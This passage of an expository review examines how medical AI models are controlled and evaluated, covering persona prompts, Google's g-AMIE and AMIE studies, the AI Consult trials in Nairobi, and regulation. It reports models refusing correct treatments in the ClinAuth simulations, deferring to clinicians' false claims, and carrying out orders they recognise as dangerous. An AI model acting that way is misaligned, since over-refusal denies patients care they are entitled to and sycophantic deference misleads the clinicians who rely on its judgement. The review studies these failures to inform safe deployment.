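Larger models respond to roles too. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "You are an emergency department physician", to the prompts of five medical models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged the urgency of 1,466 real emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. Emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency patients and lowered it by about 10 points on the routine cases.

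We would expect this pattern if the role mainly made the models more likely to choose "emergency". A hospital that tested the prompt only in its emergency department would think the prompt had made the model more expert, and might then use it in general practice, where it does harm.

Adding "cautious" or "bold" to the physician role didn't reliably control how the models handled risk. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B called 72% of cases emergencies as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, while MedGemma-27B chose "emergency" more often as a bold physician. The words are ambiguous, since a cautious doctor might send more people to hospital or hesitate to recommend anything drastic. Telling a model how much worse one error is than another is less ambiguous, and it worked better in the triage experiment, though that experiment used different models.

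Developers can also train a model to have settings that users can control. ControlMed, a medical model from the Korean company KT, has settings for how long it reasons before answering. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ControlMed*, trained it on the same reasoning condensed to three lengths, each with its own marker. Users choose a length by adding its marker to their question. The table shows the model's accuracy at each setting.

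| Reasoning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA (research abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Short | 71.3% | 59.7% | 77.5% |
| Medium | 71.2% | 59.9% | 77.3% |
| Long | 72.5% | 60.6% | 77.2% |
| Full | 78.0% | 62.2% | 77.7% |

The markers controlled length, with the short setting producing the least text and the full setting the most, but they gave much less control over accuracy. Accuracy was nearly the same with short, medium and long reasoning, and on research abstracts even turning reasoning off made little difference. More reasoning can also lead to errors. When asked why a journal had reclassified a study of 14 patients, the model answered correctly at medium length, but at full length its reasoning led it to wrongly blame the small sample. Lee and colleagues have not tested the settings with clinicians, who would need to know when longer reasoning is worth the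 wait.

An update can change a model's behaviour even if the prompt stays the same. Few studies have tested this directly in medicine, but the triage experiment illustrates the risk. When the prompt stated no priority, the implied cost ratios varied widely between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. An operator who replaced one model with another, or lowered the reasoning level to save money, could therefore unintentionally change how many patients the system sends to hospital.

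A hospital can check how each change to a model affects its behaviour by rerunning a fixed set of reviewed cases. Suppose the old model refers 60 of 200 cases and the new one refers 80. Staff can read the cases where the two models' advice differs and decide whether the new advice is better.

### g-AMIE

g-AMIE, an experimental system from Google, combines instructions with outside checks. It interviews patients by text but must not give individual medical advice, which means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the process:

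1. A dialogue agent, with instructions not to give advice, takes the patient's history until it can draw up a list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks further questions to tell those diagnoses apart, then summarises the history and invites the patient to correct it.
3. Before each message goes out, a guardrail agent checks it for individual advice and can revise it up to three times.
4. Another agent writes a clinical note with proposed diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
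5. A primary care physician reviews the transcript, edits the note and the message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do this later, so nobody has to supervise the conversation live.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, 20 in each group, had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Another 20 physicians, with more experience, reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and 19 more rated the results.

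| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE kept to its limits about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In the six consultations where a rater suspected advice, none definitely contained any, and one borderline example was a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure. Still, 60 consultations are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 6%. Only one person rated each conversation for advice, and the boundary is hard to draw. When three raters labelled 1,309 messages from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80%.

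The experiment also tested the whole system at once, so it can't show how much the guardrail agent added to the instruction.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was more room for edits to make them worse. The ratings may also have missed some of the edits' value, since reviewers consistently corrected invented details and often added tests or more urgent care. But independent raters thought the reviewers had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The review ensures that a physician has approved the plan, which matters for accountability, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes the plan better.

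Google's comparison with clinicians favours g-AMIE. The clinicians had to take histories by text without discussing what might be wrong, an unusual way for doctors to work and one they hadn't been trained in. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, say the results shouldn't be taken to show how these professions perform in practice. The often-quoted 40% reduction in physicians' time comes from comparing the reviews with full text consultations in an earlier study. Within this study, reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier.

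A service built this way would need an exception for emergencies. A patient who describes stroke symptoms can't wait for a physician to open the file, so the system has to be able to tell the patient to call an ambulance without approval.

### Correction and deference

A model under a clinician's control should follow the clinician's instructions, but a safe model should object when the clinician is wrong. Separating policy choices from questions of fact resolves part of this conflict. A hospital is entitled to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate and which topics a model may discuss, and the model should comply even if another choice would be better. Whether a dose is correct does not depend on who ordered it, so the model should object to a wrong dose.

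Suppose a model warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a doctor tells it to go ahead. If the doctor adds that an allergy test last month was negative, the model should change its advice, ideally after checking the record. If the doctor says only that they are the consultant, they may be right, so the model should ask for their reason rather than give in or refuse.

Models sometimes defer to a clinician's title even when the claim is false. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested models under five levels of pressure, one of which attributed false claims to a clinician named in the patient's record. Larger models were much less likely than small ones to give in to the pressure, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally did. Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent this. *Overalignment in Frontier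 LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models were more accurate overall, but could use their reasoning to justify an authority's wrong suggestion.

Giving in to a harmful order does more damage when the model can take actions. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* treats following such an order as a separate failure from hallucination. The distinction is useful because a model may recognise that an order is dangerous and carry it out anyway.

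*ClinAuth* tests whether models stop a physician's harmful decisions without blocking correct treatments. In its simulated hospital, an attending physician proposes a treatment, and a model that controls access to the patient's electronic record can let the order through or stop it. The physician's tone and the incentives built into the system vary across the simulations. In 20,000 simulations, leading models let through 37.33% of the harmful decisions and refused 17.08% of the correct treatments.

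The overall failure rate of 27.17% implies that about half the simulated orders were harmful. Real doctors make far fewer harmful orders. If 10 of every 1,000 orders were harmful, a model with these error rates would refuse about 6 of them and 169 correct ones, or roughly 27 correct orders for each harmful one. Few hospitals would let such a model refuse orders. They might accept one that warns the doctor but lets the order proceed, although most of its warnings would still be false.

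Making a model less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis may also make it less likely to correct a wrong one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, put nine models under escalating pressure to abandon correct diagnoses and found that the most knowledgeable models were not necessarily the most resistant. A form of training that rewards evidence-based resistance nearly eliminated these changes of diagnosis, which is an improvement when the first diagnosis is right. Before using such a model, a hospital should test whether it still revises its diagnosis when a clinician provides a new test result.

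Scoring schemes can have the same gap. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark for resisting sycophancy only to a model that explains why it disagrees, without giving in or becoming unhelpfully rigid. The item therefore suits only cases where the user is wrong.

A better test would vary the user's rank and correctness separately. For example, a model might accept 95% of objections from consultants and 20% from nurses, whether or not the objections are valid. If each group made half of the valid objections and half of the mistaken ones, the model would accept 57.5% of both kinds. It would look responsive to correction but could not tell valid objections from mistaken ones. A test in which only consultants are right would not reveal this.

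### What instructions, training and outside checks can assure

An operator has three broad ways to control a model, and they offer different kinds of assurance.

| Control | How to change it | What it can assure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Edit the prompt | A tendency, which the operator has to measure for each model and setting |
| Training | Retrain or replace the model | A tendency that is often stronger, on cases like those in training |
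| Outside check | Change the software or the staff's procedure | That a step always happens, though the step may not catch the error |

Instructions are easy to write and anyone can read them, so they are the natural place to state a hospital's priorities, but they are weak protection against serious harm. In tests by Ping and colleagues, even putting the correct answer in the system prompt only slightly reduced how often models gave in to a false claim after answering.

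Training can change a model's behaviour more, but most hospitals depend on the developer to do it. The steering experiment used a related method, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it runs. With this method, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters resisted false claims about as well as models with 120 billion or more. Like a linear probe, this method needs access to the model's internals.

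A check outside the model can guarantee only what ordinary software can enforce. In g-AMIE, the software can withhold the message containing the diagnosis and plan until a physician approves it, no matter how persuasive the patient is or what mistakes the model makes. The guardrail agent offers no such guarantee, because it is a language model that judges what counts as advice.

Adding a second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a dialogue model gives forbidden advice in 10% of consultations and a screening model catches 90% of those cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, forbidden advice reaches the patient in 1% of consultations. But suppose half of the forbidden advice is subtle, such as a hint that a symptom is nothing to worry about, and the screening model catches only 40% of it. Even if the screening model catches everything else, the rate is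 3%. An operator can estimate the real rate only by having people read a sample of the messages the screening model let through.

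## What happens when the models are used in care

A reliable model does not guarantee a reliable decision, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. That person has to notice a warning, understand it and act on it in time, and each step loses some of the benefit. Suppose doctors make 100 serious errors and a model warns about 80 of them. If the doctors notice 90% of the warnings, understand 90% of those and act in time on 70% of the ones they understand, the model prevents about 45 of the 100 errors.

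Losses like these may explain why, in *First, do NOHARM*, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems working alone.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite error is to dismiss correct advice, perhaps out of distrust, habit or haste. Persuading staff to trust a system more will reduce this second error but increase automation bias, unless they can tell good advice from bad.

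Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a model is right in 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 180 cases only the model is right, and in 80 only the doctor is. How many cases the doctor gets right with the model's help depends on what the doctor does when the two disagree.

| Doctor's response to the model's corrections | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 800 |
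| Accepts half, whether good or bad | 850 |
| Accepts them all | 900 |
| Accepts 80% of good ones and 30% of bad ones | 920 |

Only the last doctor does better than the model alone. Showing doctors the model's confidence could help them be selective in this way, but only if that confidence is higher when the model is right.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics, nearly all of them in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and returns one of three colours:

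- Green, a tick, means no concerns.
- Yellow, a bell that the officer can choose to open, means moderate concerns.
- Red, a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, means a serious safety concern.

The officer makes every decision and can leave a plan unchanged after a red alert. The colours show how serious a concern is, not how likely the model is to be right about it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how small design choices affected whether officers used the advice. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically, at first when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The final version runs whenever the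 officer finishes a part of the record.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. For the other half, the model assessed each visit but displayed nothing. The rollout therefore compared showing warnings with hiding them, across nearly 40,000 visits.

At first, showing officers the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, counting the alerts that one group wasn't shown. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told officers how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

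The benefit to care also seemed to grow. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer. The model stayed the same, but coaching may not explain the whole increase, because Penda also made the tool faster and refined its instructions during the first month. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so the increase itself could be due to chance.

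These figures come from physicians who rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers the later period. The error rates are derived from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
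| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only a little more than chance would predict on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), so the absolute error rates are uncertain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the research and took part in the analysis. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% when physicians rated the records and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did, so using only the AI judge would have made the tool look considerably better.

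Errors were also common in visits that ended with a green rating. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final colour for treatment was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. The colours therefore separated better treatment from worse, but an officer who took green as approval would have missed many problems. For tests, the colours were no guide to errors, with error rates of 31% for green, 33% for yellow and 29% for red.

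### Which alerts the officers followed

A separate trial of AI Consult began in the same network four days after the rollout ended. As part of that trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, judging whether the advice was good and whether the officer had followed it (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

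| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers fully followed unsafe advice at about the same rate as good advice, although they were more likely to reject unsafe advice outright. Because good advice was much more common, rejecting it was the bigger problem in practice. Officers rejected 206 pieces of good advice and fully followed nine pieces of unsafe advice.

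The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. That seems harsh, since it approved just 86 of the 573 responses that followed the advice in part. An officer may have had good reasons not to follow all of it, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

With only 42 pieces of unsafe advice, the true rate at which officers fully followed it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 36%. The model may also have made mistakes mainly in cases that officers found difficult. An experiment that gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice in randomly chosen cases would avoid this problem and measure automation bias more directly.

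An alert can still make a large difference to one patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. The tool couldn't hear the heart, so the benefit depended on Njeri examining the child and recognising the sound.

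### Whether patients did better

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues is the best evidence so far on whether AI Consult helps patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and analysed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

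Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for other reasons, the raw comparison can be misleading. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and officers, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Even so, the trial doesn't establish a benefit, because the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000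 patients to one more.

The tool did improve the records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, and a better record doesn't always mean better care. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a British research centre involved in the trial, therefore overstates the result a little. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The error rates from the earlier rollout call for the same caution, because physicians judged those from records too.

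Even a real improvement in care might have been too small for the trial to detect. In the rollout, physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most of those errors can't have led to failure within two weeks. If the tool reduced failures by 12.7%, as it did treatment errors, they would fall from 20 to about 17.5 per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Detecting the smaller change with the same statistical power would take about 90,000 patients, and more after accounting for patients who saw the same officer.

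Two features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit. Unlike the rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Many officers had also just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult, during which they learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If some of these officers then joined the group without the tool, they may have kept those habits.

The researchers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

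### AMIE with real patients

AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot and the basis for g-AMIE, talks to patients directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment in the next few days described their problem to AMIE by text. AMIE asked questions, summarised the history for the patient to correct and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician.

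A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became distressed or asked to end it, or if the chatbot, AMIE, might cause harm. The physician then spoke to the patient to correct any mistakes. No conversation met the criteria for stopping. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors made clarifications or corrections on three occasions, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. That article covers the version of the study that Schaekermann announced in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

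There were no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants had to have a computer and speak English as their main language. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, which was the point in dispute in the tests of ChatGPT Health.

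Eight weeks later, doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish a final diagnosis. It was AMIE's first suggestion for 56% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, among its first three for 75% and among its first seven for 90%. However, 52 of the diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. That clinician may have read AMIE's list beforehand, and automation bias could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference could also be due to chance or to self-limiting illnesses being easier to diagnose.

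Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's working list of diagnoses after each message. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether or not its final list was right, so a clinician couldn't have used its growing confidence to decide which lists to doubt. Many models show the same weakness on exam questions.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the visits, and in 16 of these (27%) they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. The study's software was separate from the clinic's records, so staff had to email the documents. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found AMIE helpful 75% of the time, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these changes were for the better.

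### Simulated consultations, clinics and laboratory tests

AMIE's management plans compared better with clinicians' plans in simulated consultations than in the clinic. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, with actors playing the patients over several visits. Specialists rated its management decisions at least as good as the physicians' and its plans more precise. In the Boston clinic, physicians who didn't know the source of each plan found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective.

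The two comparisons used different versions of AMIE, but the setting may explain much of the difference. The simulated cases reflected published British guidelines, which AMIE could search. In a real clinic, a good plan also depends on what the patient can manage and what the local service offers. The clinicians in Boston had further advantages, since they could examine the patient and many had read AMIE's conversation.

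Simulated consultations still have some advantages over studies in clinics. Researchers can give the same case to a model and a doctor, know the right answer in advance and include emergencies without risking anyone's health. But actors follow a script, and real patients don't always raise the expected problem. In Boston, two people had to leave the study because the problem they raised with AMIE differed from the one recorded for their appointment.

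The main field studies differ in what they can establish.

| | Penda rollout | Penda trial | AMIE in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,347 patients | 98 patients |
| Comparison | Officers randomly given alerts or not | Officers randomly given the tool or not | None |
| Who made the decisions | Clinical officer | Clinical officer | Patient's clinician |
| Main safeguards | Compulsory red alerts, review of safety reports | The same alerts, independent safety board | Physician watching every conversation |
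| Main result | 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear change in treatment failure | No safety stops |

None of these studies tested a model acting alone. The Boston study found no harm when AMIE was used with a physician watching, so a hospital that removed the physician to save money could not rely on that result. All three studies used models that were old by late 2026, including GPT-4o in Kenya and Gemini 2.5 in Boston. Newer models may give better advice, but it will help only if clinicians read it.

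Laboratory tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use by leaving out a clinician who would catch its mistakes. Ye and colleagues argue that the evidence a system needs should depend on what it is allowed to do. A tool that only explains medical terms mainly needs to be accurate and clear. One that recommends treatment also needs calibrated confidence, and one that prepares orders for approval needs tests of whether it uses other software safely and leaves a record people can check. By this standard, a high exam score is a reasonable start for a tool that explains terms but very weak evidence for one that prepares orders.

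Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study of real patients, run with the US healthcare provider Included Health. Its randomised design would supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. Google has also tested a version of AMIE that holds video consultations, but only with actors, and still describes it as a research system.

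### What regulators ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both address performance and what happens after release. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the main provisions.

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | FDA, for planned changes to a device |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and declare it | Set acceptance criteria before making a change |
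| Patients covered | Use representative data and examine it for bias | Test on the intended patients, and stay within the authorised use |
| Information for users | Give instructions that let users interpret the output | – |
| After release | Monitor performance and risks in real use | Define what will trigger a change, such as drift in the data |

The FDA's provisions concern a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If an updated model fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer should not release it. Extending the model to a new group of patients may require a new application.

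Neither set of rules, as Kelly describes them, specifies a minimum accuracy or a maximum calibration error. Omitting these limits is sensible in law that covers everything from skin photographs to sepsis alerts, but it leaves hospitals to decide how accurate and well calibrated a model must be. The rules also don't explicitly require a model to report its confidence or to abstain when that confidence is low.

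Some tools fall outside device regulation. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was beyond its remit, even though the tool comments on diagnoses and prescriptions. Ethics committees and county authorities approved the trial, and an independent board monitored its safety, but those protections applied only to the research, so a clinic that adopts a similar tool outside a trial has to arrange its own.

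### Three explicit promises

Kelly proposes that a developer should make three promises about a clinical model, which the hospital can then check:

- Reliability: the model is well calibrated.
- Scope and equity: the developer states which patients and settings the model is for, and it performs consistently across relevant groups of them.
- Shift and uncertainty: when the model meets unfamiliar data, its uncertainty rises and it can pass the case to a person.

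For each promise, the developer supplies evidence, such as reliability diagrams and results by age, sex and ethnicity. The hospital checks this evidence before using the model, once a year, and whenever the model or the patients change. If a measure is materially worse than at approval, the hospital investigates and can require recalibration or retraining, or suspend the model. Kelly calls this a contract, meaning a professional agreement that doesn't settle who is legally liable for an error.

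The proposal's main strength is that it specifies in advance what counts as failure and who must respond. Kelly illustrates it with PrISM, a prototype that screens referrals to a Danish online mental health service, using data from 1,068 patients. The model could abstain when its uncertainty exceeds that of 95% of validation cases. Under normal conditions, it would then abstain on about 5% of referrals, or about 20 a month if the service receives 400. A rise to 50 would suggest that the patients or the data had changed.

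Negative log-likelihood, one of the measures in this example, wouldn't work as described. Kelly suggests that PrISM could abstain when it is high, but it is the −log p from temperature scaling, which depends on the correct answer, so nobody can calculate it for a new patient. Entropy, which Kelly also lists, can be calculated without the correct answer, though it would still miss confident mistakes.

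Because failure is measured against the model's own starting point, a model that was badly calibrated when the hospital approved it could stay that way for years without counting as a failure. If a model performs poorly for a group of patients, one permitted response is to exclude that group from its stated scope. This protects those patients from bad advice, but it could leave them with a worse service than everybody else unless the hospital provides an alternative. An annual check may also be too infrequent for a model used with hundreds of patients a day.

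The promises also concern the model, but the evidence from Nairobi suggests that much of the benefit depends on the staff. In the first month there, AI Consult could have met all three promises while officers left most of its red alerts unresolved. Penda noticed because it tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. A hospital could add that figure to the agreement, and regularly review whether staff were right to follow or reject the advice. It shouldn't aim for zero unresolved alerts, because some of the advice will be wrong.
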